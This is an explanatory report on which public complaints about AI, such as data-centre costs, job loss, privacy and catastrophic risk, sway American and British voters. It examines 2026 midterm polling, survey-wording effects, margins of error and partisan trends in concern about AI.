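# Which AI Grievances Move Voters, and How That Shapes AI Safety Policy

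## How a complaint about AI can become a vote and then a law

Complaints about artificial intelligence (AI) have become part of ordinary politics in the United States and the United Kingdom, and they vary widely. Workers fear that employers will replace them with AI or quietly stop hiring. Residents object to the electricity bills, water use and noise associated with data centres, the buildings that house the servers running AI models (Joe Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026). Deepfakes, which are realistic but false images and recordings made with AI, anger the people whose faces and voices appear in them. Parents accuse chatbot makers of harming children. Writers, musicians and artists say that developers copied their work to train AI models without permission or payment. Some researchers, campaigners and members of the public warn of catastrophic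 risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control or harm on a similar scale.

A complaint about AI is a grievance when a group of people hold it against a company, a party or a government. Some grievances change how people vote and some lead to laws, but either can happen without the other, and a worry that nearly everyone shares may lead to neither.

### Being worried and voting on it

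Suppose a pollster calls a voter named Carol. She truthfully says that AI frightens her and that the government should make companies test their most powerful models before releasing them. On election day she still holds these views, but she is thinking about her grocery and heating bills, and she votes for the candidate she trusts to lower them, who opposes such tests.

Carol's wish for testing is an opinion, a view about what ought to happen. Her fear counts towards concern, the share of people who say, when asked, that something about AI worries them. Predicting her vote also requires knowing the electoral salience of AI, which is how much the issue affects whether and for whom people vote. Political scientists do not always use "salience" so strictly. *A review of public issue salience* (Dennison, 2019) found the concept underspecified and at times contradictory.

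Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out a standard way of making the idea exact. A voter measures the distance between her own position on each issue and a candidate's position, multiplies it by the weight she gives that issue, and adds up the results. In symbols the total is Σ bⱼ|Sⱼ − Qⱼ|, where S is the voter's position on issue j, Q is the candidate's and b is the weight. The weights sum to one, and the candidate with the smaller total suits her better. With invented numbers for Carol, on a ten-point scale, the sums come out like this:

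| | Distance from Carol on prices | Distance from Carol on AI | Total if AI weighs 0.1 | Total if AI weighs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2 | 8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Candidate B | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

When Carol gives AI a weight of 0.1 and prices a weight of 0.9, she votes for A, even though she disagrees sharply with A about AI. She switches to B once the weight on AI passes 0.2, when prices still matter to her almost four times as much. An issue can therefore decide a vote without being the voter's main issue. But if A and B held the same view on AI, giving AI more weight would not move her from one to the other.

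Voters do not calculate this sum. Party loyalty decides many votes before any issue comes up, and the formula puts it in an error term. Wlezien also distinguishes between an issue being important and being a problem. A father may care a great deal about his children's safety online but think the government is handling it well, so he will not name it when asked what is wrong with the country.

### From a harm to a law

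A grievance goes through several steps before it becomes law, and it can stall at any of them. People feel a harm or hear of one, they blame somebody for it, parties offer them a choice on the issue, the issue affects how they vote, and legislators respond.

The process can stall before anyone complains. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) described how injuries become legal disputes through "naming, blaming, claiming", and thought that naming, or recognising that something has hurt you, might matter most. In their example, shipyard workers took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath, and asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when they stopped doing so. AI harms vary in how easily people can recognise them. A job applicant may never learn that a screening program rejected her, but a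 household sees its power bill every month. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people know of that risk only through warnings.

The next step is blame. Felstiner and his co-authors say an injury becomes a grievance when the sufferer attributes it to someone's fault and believes that something might be done about it. They exclude complaints against no one in particular, such as those about the weather "or perhaps inflation". Inflation is a doubtful example, since voters regularly punish governments for rising prices, but it does suggest that much depends on whether somebody supplies a culprit. Maricopa's *Developing Causal Stories* summarises a scheme by the political scientist Deborah Stone, which separates accidents, which are nobody's fault, from harms that a person or company knowingly caused. A worker who loses a job may blame the developer of an AI model, the employer, the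 state of the economy or bad luck. Opponents of a data centre usually know which company wants to build it and which officials can refuse permission.

Legislators seem to worry about being blamed more than voters think about blaming them. Two survey experiments in *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, a preprint, tested whether people's policy preferences depend on how easily a problem can be traced to the actions of those in office. Legislators' preferences did, but prospective voters' did not. These are survey answers, however, and legislators may behave differently in office.

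Voters can act on a grievance only if the ballot gives them a choice about it, and the kind of choice depends on the kind of issue. Voters and parties want different outcomes on a positional issue, whereas on a valence issue nearly everyone wants the same outcome and parties compete on who can deliver it. The distinction goes back to Stokes (1963). *Spatial Models of Party Competition* argued that models placing parties and voters on a line from left to right fit real elections badly. Protecting children from sexual deepfakes is a valence issue, because no party campaigns against it. A moratorium on data centres, a temporary halt to new building, is a positional issue. Its supporters want to protect bills and water supplies, while an industry association quoted in ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) warned that communities would lose tax revenue.

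A single grievance can combine a goal that nearly everyone shares with a dispute over how to reach it. *Party strategies* (Magyar, Wagner and Zur, 2023) uses the economy as an example. All voters prefer a strong one, but they disagree over whether higher or lower taxes and benefits will produce it. Similarly, nearly everyone wants affordable electricity, but people disagree over whether to stop data centres to get it. If the parties take the same side in that dispute, the grievance gives voters no reason to prefer one of them. On a valence issue, the parties agree from the start, and the issue changes votes only when people think one party would do the job better. Political scientists call a lasting reputation for doing the job better issue ownership.

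Even a clear choice has little effect if voters are preoccupied with other issues. The political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison explained in Good Authority (2024) that people can think hard about only a handful of issues at a time. A recession or a pandemic can therefore push an unresolved worry down the list, and campaigners have limited power to push it back up. *Explaining Europe's transformed electoral landscape* (Dennison and Kriesi, 2023) argues that salience results from trends in society and influences parties more than they influence it.

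Campaigners can attach a grievance to an issue that already weighs heavily with voters. ABC News reported that in 2026 scepticism about data centres often blended with the Democrats' message on the cost of living. Carol, who votes on prices, could vote against a data centre because of her power bill, without giving any weight to AI itself. Her vote would then be weak evidence of whether she wants her representative to regulate AI models.

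A grievance can also affect policy when few voters share it, provided they care enough. Kustov and Dennison describe "issue publics", groups of citizens who feel intensely about one topic, turn out to vote on it, give money and write to their representatives. They cite American gun control, where a smaller and more motivated group has blocked measures that polls show a majority supports. This kind of pressure can work even when the issue changes few votes.

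Finally, legislators may respond to votes already cast or to votes they fear in the next election. Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, modelled both mechanisms for the American House, Senate, presidency and Supreme Court. In the first, elections replace the people in office, and in the second, officeholders look ahead to the next election and adjust. They found that policy followed changes in public opinion, though how far and by which mechanism varied between institutions. The second mechanism can work quickly. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin in 2026, opposed any moratorium on data centres when he began his campaign but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent, ABC News reported.

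Fear can also lead politicians to do nothing. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Some politicians respond by backing the popular position, as Crowley's critics might say he did. Others keep the subject off the agenda or leave the decision to somebody else.

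Conversions like Crowley's do not seem to be the usual route. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws in 10 states with how each legislator's district later voted on the same law in a referendum. The legislator's vote matched the district's 66% of the time. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's position, the legislator followed ideology in 72% of cases. Legislators were no more likely to vote with their districts if they held competitive seats, could run for reelection, or were under heavy media attention. The 66% may understate how often legislators agree with their districts in general, because citizens had challenged every law in the sample.

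Matsusaka studied votes on particular laws, while Stimson and colleagues measured the broad drift of policy, so their results do not flatly contradict each other. Matsusaka's results are the closer guide to what happens to an AI bill. They suggest that a grievance becomes law mainly when voters elect people who already agree with it, whatever issue those voters had in mind. Even if the legislature agrees, in the United States a president or governor can veto a bill, a court can strike down a law, and Congress can override state laws on the same subject (pre-emption).

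### The American and British elections

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, halfway through the president's four-year term, Americans filled every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of those in the Senate, and many state offices. Miller (2026) reported in *Balance of power latest* that Democrats took both chambers of Congress from the Republicans. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave them 220 of the 435 House seats and 53 of the 100 Senate seats, including two independents, with some races still open. The new Congress meets in January 2027 and will need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto by President Donald Trump, a Republican who champions the AI industry. Some voters also decided on data centres directly, through 41 ballot measures across 10 states, according to Joe Edwards.

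AI's effect on the national result is debatable. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win, while ABC News reported that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters. Both may be right, since a lesser issue can decide a close race. But a national swing is a poor test of any one issue, because the president's party usually loses seats at midterms and Democrats would probably have gained some even without the data centre issue.

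The United Kingdom last held a general election in July 2024, when Labour won a landslide after 14 years out of power (Edwards, *Elected on a promise of better times, Keir Starmer failed to deliver*, 2026). One Labour prime minister has since replaced another. Keir Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026 (Carey, *Keir Starmer resigns*, 2026). Andy Burnham, who had returned to Parliament in June through a by-election (a vote to fill a single vacant seat), succeeded him on 20 July (Knox, *Andy Burnham appointed Britain's new prime minister*, 2026) and was still in office in late October (Petrov, *UK Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026*, 2026). British law allows a new prime minister to take office without a general election if they have the support of the House of Commons.

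Scotland, Wales and many English councils held elections in May 2026, but none of these elected members of the House of Commons, and the next general election need not come before August 2029. A British government with a secure majority can pass most of the laws it wants, so once ministers adopt a grievance, there are fewer stages at which it can be blocked than in Washington. The evidence since 2024 on whether AI sways British voters in a general election comes from opinion polls.

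## Why polls put AI's weight in the vote anywhere from 1% to over half

American pollsters' figures for AI's weight in the 2026 midterms run from 1% to more than half. The low figure comes from Gallup, which asked adults to name the country's most important problem in their own words. 1% gave answers that fell under "Advancement of computers/technology". The high figure comes from NBC News, which asked people who had voted how much AI and data centres counted in their choice for Congress. 56% called them a crucial or major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also gave a figure of over half. The two networks have shared an exit poll (a survey of people who have just voted) at past elections, so both may be reporting the same measurement.

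Other polls fall in between. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which registered voters rated how much each issue mattered to their vote. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the data centre figure from that survey, along with results from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC). Christian Britschgi discussed an October NBC poll in the libertarian magazine Reason. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects exit poll results and a survey by the firm TrueDot.ai. Brent Buchanan, who heads the Republican polling firm Cygnal, gave another figure in a webinar after the election. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes it without the question's wording or the sample size, so it is the hardest of these figures to assess.

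| Poll | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, adults, autumn 2026 (probably October) | Most important problem facing the country, in the respondent's own words | Computers and technology 1%; government and poor leadership 30% | Gallup |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the respondent's vote | AI 1%, the bottom option | Mills |
| NBC News, voters, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres 3% | Reason |
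| TrueDot.ai, 1,952 registered voters, 29 October | Most important issue in the respondent's vote | Data centres 3%, 14th of 15 issues | Lundry |
| AP Voter Poll, midterm voters | How much AI data centres counted in the vote | "Crucial" for about 25% | Lundry |
| Gallup, registered voters, 1–19 October | How important each issue was to the vote for Congress | Data centre construction "extremely important" for 30%; Iran 47% | EconoTimes |
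| AP-NORC, 1,119 adults, 8–12 October | Which issues were among the most important in the vote | AI 35%; economy 85% | EconoTimes |
| NBC News exit poll, midterm voters | How much AI and data centres counted in the vote for Congress | Crucial 23%, major 33%; cost of living 89% for the two combined | Lundry |

### Five answers from one survey

A single TrueDot survey produced most of this range, so differences between pollsters, weeks and samples explain little of it. Of the registered voters surveyed, 3% called data centres the most important issue in their vote, and 10% picked them as a priority for Washington in 2027. While 23% said that the facilities themselves had affected their vote, 33% or 57% said that candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, depending on the question's wording.

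The last pair of figures comes from an experiment that Lundry describes. TrueDot randomly split its sample in half. It asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Of all respondents in that half, 33% reported an influence. The gap was 24 points, and with roughly 976 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than five or six.

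The direct question assumes some influence and asks only how much. A voter who barely thought about data centres can easily answer "some", and may feel better informed for doing so. The filtered figure is probably nearer the truth, though it may be too low, because people can also say "no" to avoid a follow-up question. OpenAI, which depends on data centres to run its models, paid for the survey and would presumably welcome a low number. That interest is a reason to be cautious about the choice of questions, but it cannot explain the gap between the two halves of the sample, which TrueDot assigned at random.

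### Choosing an issue and rating it

The cost of living produces a similar spread. In Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026), 15% of registered voters named it in July 2026 when asked to say, in their own words, which one issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to discuss. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters, 29% chose it from a list of 16 as the biggest issue facing the country, and 45% put it first or second. In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) let 3,000 midterm voters choose five issues, and 60% included inflation and the cost of living. The figure was 84% for AP-NORC and 89% in NBC's exit poll. The samples and dates differ, but the cost of living can hardly have become six times as important between July and November, and the polls with higher figures gave voters more room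 to mention it.

Few respondents chose AI when polls limited how many issues they could name. In Pew's poll, AI fell below 4%, the lowest share listed. On Puck's list, 2% called AI the biggest issue and 4% ranked it first or second.

An issue can affect votes even if it polls at 2%. In the same Puck survey, 1% chose abortion as the biggest issue and 2% put it first or second, but few campaign managers would conclude that abortion never decides an American's vote. Taxes did no better than AI. A question that allows one choice records only the issue at the top of each person's list, so Carol would still have named prices after AI had changed her vote.

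Rating questions have the opposite fault. They let respondents rate AI as more important without lowering any other issue, whereas in Wlezien's formula any weight added to AI must come from another issue. The five AP-NORC shares that EconoTimes lists, from the economy at 85% down to AI at 35%, add up to 337%, so the average respondent counted more than three of those five issues among the most important. NBC's exit poll shows the same pattern, with corruption in government at 90%, the war in Iran at 74% and immigration enforcement at 73%, all well above AI and data centres.

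Ratings may also reflect general anger at the party in power. Saad reported that Democrats rated most issues in Gallup's October survey as more important than Republicans did. A Democrat furious with the president can mark every issue as extremely important, including one she has never considered when voting.

However, the rating polls' results are closer than their headlines suggest. In NBC's poll, 23% called AI and data centres crucial, as did about 25% in the AP Voter Poll, while 30% in Gallup's called data centre construction extremely important. News reports reach "over half" only by adding the 33% who chose "major", NBC's second-highest rating.

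AI's share depends less on whether people answer in their own words than on whether they may give several answers. Open questions do lower that share, because someone who blames a data centre for her power bill may say "inflation", and Gallup's staff will record her answer under that heading. Complaints about AI companies could also end up in Gallup's categories for energy or corporate corruption. In its July survey, Gallup (2026) recorded less than 0.5% for computers and technology, even though respondents could name more than one problem and the answers added up to 133%. But when Puck and NBC gave people a list that included AI and allowed only one choice, the figure was still only 2% or 3%.

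### Technology, AI and data centres

Pollsters also asked about different things. Gallup's open-ended category covers computers and technology in general, AP-NORC asked about artificial intelligence, and Gallup's rating question was about data centre construction. NBC's exit poll combined AI and data centres in one item, so a voter who objected only to construction near her home could give the same answer as one who feared for her job.

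*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found in September that Americans had mixed views of AI, which a majority reported using at least once a day, but overwhelmingly unfavourable views of data centres. A high figure for data centres is therefore poor evidence of how people feel about AI models. None of the questions in the table mentioned catastrophic risk or the testing of models, so a legislator cannot learn from NBC's 56% whether voters would reward a frontier safety law (one that puts testing, reporting or security duties on developers of the most capable models).

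### How much is chance?

Sampling error explains very little of the range. If a pollster interviews n randomly chosen people and a share p of them give some answer, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In 19 polls out of 20, the true share is within that margin of p.

Real polls are less precise than this formula implies, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population. For AP-NORC's sample of 1,119 people, the formula gives a margin of error of 2.9 points at a share of 50%, but AP-NORC reported 3.9, which is what the formula gives for a simple random sample of about 630. With a sample of that size, the margin on the 35% AP-NORC found for AI is 3.7 points, so the true share was probably between 31% and 39%.

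For an estimate of 1%, the same sample gives a margin of 0.8 points, but the formula works poorly so close to zero. A standard correction, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 0.5% to 2.1% for an estimate of 1%, and 1.9% to 4.6% for an estimate of 3%. If Gallup and NBC had samples of roughly this precision, chance might explain much of the difference between their 1% and 3%, but it could not raise either number to 30%.

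AP-NORC's 35% may describe only registered voters, not all adults. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026), an earlier story on what seems to be the same poll, put the Iran war at 62% among all adults, while the later story put it at 64%. If the later figures do cover only registered voters, the sample is smaller and the margin of error wider, but not by enough to change the comparison with the economy.

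### A problem is not the same as a priority

Most-important-problem questions ask people to name the biggest problem or issue facing the country, and Gallup's open-ended version is the best known. Gallup has asked Americans this question for decades, so researchers can track how concern about an issue rises and falls without worrying that a change in wording caused the shift.

Wlezien objects that the question mixes an issue's importance with how much of a problem it is. When unemployment rises, for example, more people name the economy, but they may have cared about it just as much when unemployment was low. He found that most of the movement over time in Americans' answers about the economy and foreign affairs reflected changes in how much of a problem each subject was. When he examined opinion on defence spending, he could learn little, if anything, from the answers about how important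 the issue was to people.

The objection is especially strong for AI because many of its feared harms lie in the future. A voter might think keeping control of advanced AI matters most and still name inflation because prices are hurting her now. Another may name technology as the country's worst problem but see no difference between the candidates on it. The question is also about the country's problems, and people do not always vote on those.

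Growth in the numbers is open to the same doubt, because people could be noticing more trouble with AI without giving it more weight when they choose a candidate. Boudreau found that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September 2026, more than double the share in December. Britschgi points out that even 3% for data centres is a change from 2024, when he thinks nobody would have named them. Both comparisons are more informative than a single percentage, and they suggest that AI has moved up the public's list of priorities.

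### Making voters choose

Conjoint experiments avoid this problem by not asking people to explain their choices. A researcher shows each participant two invented candidates side by side and asks which one they would vote for. A computer randomly assigns each candidate's party, age, plan for grocery prices and position on testing AI models. The participant then judges several more pairs. Because positions are assigned at random, candidates who favour testing are otherwise similar, on average, to those who don't, so any difference in how often participants choose them must come from that position.

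If candidates who favour testing win 53% of their contests and candidates who oppose it win 47%, the effect is six points. The researcher can compare this, in the same units, with the effect of a promise to cut power bills or of belonging to the participant's own party. Participants cannot call everything crucial, because picking the candidate they prefer on AI sometimes means accepting the wrong party or a worse plan for prices.

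The method is seriously limited as a measure of salience because participants see each candidate's view of AI, which they might never learn in a real campaign. The result shows how AI would affect votes if everyone knew where the candidates stood. An average effect of six points can also come from a large group with a mild preference or a small group that cares intensely, and researchers can't tell which from the average alone. Commentators on the midterms have based their arguments on exit polls, advertising and election returns rather than experiments like this.

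A harder test would use real votes, comparing the change since the previous election in precincts near a proposed data centre with the change in similar precincts elsewhere. If, hypothetically, the Democratic share rose from 44% to 53% near the sites and from 45% to 52% elsewhere, the proposals might account for two points of the nine-point rise. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the proposals. But developers look for cheap land and power, so the places they choose may have been changing politically for other reasons.

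The closest thing to such a test in the post-election argument is a comparison of candidates' advertising. Britschgi cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. He suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, leaving Democrats little to gain by attacking them. It is also possible that campaigns in difficult seats were more willing to try the message. Either explanation could produce the pattern in the raw comparison.

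Local ballot measures are real votes as well, and opponents of data centres won almost all of them. The results are a good guide to opinion on data centres, but each measure covers a single question, so voters could oppose a data centre without giving up a preferred party or a plan for the cost of living.

### Did AI matter in the midterms?

Those who think AI barely mattered can point to its place near the bottom of the lists, and to signs that voters were preoccupied with other things. NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Survey* (2026) reported that registered voters surveyed in five battleground states in late October did not consider data centres a major priority. When Xu and colleagues asked midterm voters what message they wanted to send, 27% called for change and 24% expressed opposition to Trump. In the AP Voter Poll, which covered all 50 states, most voters appeared exhausted and exasperated by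 the president, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

How Republicans voted is stronger evidence. CBS News reported that most of them opposed having a data centre in their area, yet they still voted mostly for Republican candidates. For most of these voters, opposition to data centres evidently did not outweigh party, though it may have for a minority.

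The rival interpretation is that data centres fed anger over the cost of living. Chow and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) both credit the backlash with helping Democrats. Britschgi notes that voters' main worry about data centres was higher electricity prices, and that cost-of-living issues topped NBC's October poll. Lundry calls 2026 an affordability election in which data centres were the visible part. He argues that people can vote down a building but not the price of groceries.

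Some of the evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. But Climate Power, the campaign group that released the poll, has an interest in the result, and voters can prefer a party on one issue while voting on another. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres, so this pattern would appear even if the issue had changed nobody's vote.

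The two accounts are largely compatible. If Carol blames a data centre for her power bill, she will still tell a pollster that her main issue was the cost of living. AI will score 1% in the poll even though data centres contributed to votes like hers. The polls are good evidence that few Americans voted mainly on AI, but they don't show how much of the anger over prices would have existed without data centres. Nearly all of it might have, since groceries and fuel were expensive everywhere.

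Researchers could test whether data centres added to voters' anger over electricity prices by comparing places where bills rose by the same amount, some with a data centre proposal and some without. A larger swing to the Democrats in places with a proposal would suggest that they did, while an equal swing would suggest that voters were reacting to prices alone. The comparison should separate races in which one candidate defended data centres from races in which both opposed them, because only the first kind gave voters a choice on the issue.

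A conjoint experiment could test the same idea more cleanly. Some invented candidates would promise to lower power bills, and others, chosen at random, would make the same promise but also blame data centres for rising bills. If the candidates who blamed data centres won more votes, campaigners would have reason to think that mentioning data centres makes a complaint about prices more persuasive. Interviewing the same voters before and after a developer announced a local project would show whether any of them changed their vote.

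## What Americans and Britons say worries them about AI

Pollsters disagree about how much AI counts in the vote, but they largely agree that people worry about it. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys from 2026. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. He used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out polls of volunteers, which can mislead badly. In one volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, 3% did.

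Wording still affects how lopsided the answers look. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm and 34% expected it to do more good. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and in June 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority called AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. Few Americans are enthusiastic about AI, but many see both good and bad in it.

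### How fast concern rose

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The percentages who said "more concerned", by age, come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
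|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT and similar chatbots came into wide use. The national figure has barely moved since. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the change from 50% to 52% in the past year could easily be chance.

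Overall concern has stayed steady, but since 2023 it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Estimates for a single age group are less precise than the total, but the older group's figure fell in each of the three surveys after 2023, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. The reason for it is unclear. Worry about work is an obvious possible explanation for the rise among adults under 30, 73% of whom now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

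Whether younger people now worry more about AI than older people depends on the question. In Pew's survey, people over 65 are still the most concerned. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But the polling company YouGov (2026) found in late spring that 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older Americans.

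In a second series, Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans each year whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, most of all among young adults. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the share who see more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year when Pew's figure rose by two points. The two questions measure different things. Someone who is already "more concerned than excited" can grow more alarmed without changing their answer to Pew's question. Someone who thought AI's effects were balanced may also decide that they are harmful without feeling differently about AI.

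British opinion has moved in the same direction. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several years, found mixed evidence on whether people were more positive or negative, though opinion in both countries may lean towards concern. When the polling company Opinium surveyed Britons for King's College London in April 2026, more were negative than positive, but many were undecided. In July, the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported that adults increasingly believed AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

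YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed in September, in a week when warnings about AI were in the news. Concern measured in such weeks can rise briefly and then fade, so the July finding is better evidence of a lasting trend. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that the worries centred on privacy and trust, though half of Britons used AI every week. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same combination among Americans, whose use of AI grew as their views of it worsened. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that people want the industry left alone.

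### How Democrats became the more worried party

For several years Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did, but that has since reversed. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, Roser notes, they were 49% and 56%.

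Opposition to Trump cannot explain all of this, because the Democrats' figure had already risen from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. It more plausibly explains what came afterwards. Voters often adopt the views of politicians they already support, and Republicans became less worried about AI as their party's leader began promoting it.

The party gap looks larger on some other questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In the same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

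These gaps may be recent. In YouGov's late-spring poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October, Fortune reported, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and Trump was resisting one, which gave Republicans a reason to reconsider. But AP-NORC and YouGov recruit people and word their questions differently, which may explain part of the gap's growth from five points to 22.

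Even in AP-NORC's poll, most Republicans wanted slower AI development, but many Republicans also like the technology. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents viewed it unfavourably. A Republican candidate can therefore praise AI and call for caution without contradicting most of the party's voters.

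### Which worries come first

Grievances cannot be ranked by comparing separate polls. Roser cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and Pew found that 71% expected fewer jobs, but the first poll measured worry and the second measured what people expect to happen. A fair ranking needs one questionnaire that covers several grievances, and even then the result depends on how the pollster asks people to respond to the list.

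Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI helps or hurts in each of six areas. AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* gives results from a Politico poll on people's biggest concern.

In Britain, YouGov used a chatbot to interview 1,263 adults in April 2026. It asked them to imagine speaking to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, asked follow-up questions based on their answers, and sorted the responses into 14 themes. The British figures are the shares of interviewees who raised each theme.

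| Grievance | Balara: US voters who say AI hurts | Labow and Fortune: US adults who want it a high priority | RealClearPolling: Americans' biggest concern | YouGov: Britons who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 63% | – | – | 18% |
| Job loss | 56% | about 80% | 21% | 31% |
| Loss of human control and other catastrophes | – | about 80% | – | 26% |
| Scams, deepfakes and other misuse | – | – | – | 32% |
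| Electricity | – | – | costs 29%, blackouts 24% | – |
| Environmental harm | – | more than half | – | 15% |
| Use of creative work | – | – | – | 10% |

A dash means that the published results give no separate figure. YouGov's environmental theme includes the energy and water that data centres use.

Job loss is the only grievance with a figure in every column, and it ranks first or second in three of them. It ranks lower only in the Politico poll, which may be because of the answers on that poll's list. RealClearPolling presents the results in a discussion of data centres, and the list includes electricity twice, once for its cost and once for blackouts. If people could choose only one answer, 53% chose one of the two electricity answers. Combining those two and splitting job loss into "losing my job" and "my children not finding one" might have changed the order below first place.

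Concern about privacy varies most across these studies. American voters were more likely to see harm in privacy than in any other area, and in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) a majority thought AI would put their personal information at risk. But fewer than one in five of the British interviewees mentioned privacy, even though YouGov's ordinary poll in October found that it was one of the country's main concerns. The most likely reason is that people readily agree that privacy is at risk when a pollster raises it, but seldom think of it themselves. A worry like this can score highly in polls for years without anyone campaigning on it.

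The 80% figures also need careful reading. AP-NORC asked whether keeping AI under human control and protecting workers should be extremely or very important to the government. Hardly anyone opposes these goals, and the question included no trade-offs, such as slower growth or falling behind China. In separate questions, most adults also called growing the economy highly important, about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. This order suggests that Americans would put human control and jobs ahead of competing with China, but the poll did not ask them to choose.

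The British ranking also has weaknesses. YouGov says its interviewees do not represent the country because they had agreed to chat with an AI interviewer, which people who detest AI would probably refuse to do. The opening question also invited complaints that people would address to a company's leaders. The gap between misuse (32%) and jobs (31%) is too small to be meaningful. Unreliable or biased information also came up often, second only to AI's usefulness for everyday tasks, which 53% raised.

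In the American results, privacy, jobs and human control ranked near the top and environmental harm somewhat lower, though electricity was prominent in the one poll that listed it. In the British interviews, misuse and jobs ranked first, catastrophic risk was not far behind, and privacy, the environment and creative work were at the bottom. More than a quarter of interviewees raised catastrophe without a prompt, although people often assume that only specialists think about it.

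### The worries missing from the lists

The published American results contain no figure for copyright, so they don't show whether Americans care about it more or less than privacy. Leaving out copyright doesn't change the other scores when people rate each item separately, as in the Fox News and AP-NORC polls. But it can inflate the other figures when people must choose one item, because anyone who would have chosen copyright has to choose something else or give no answer. For example, if 5% of Americans would have named copyright as their biggest concern and most of them chose job loss instead, the figure for job loss would be several points too high.

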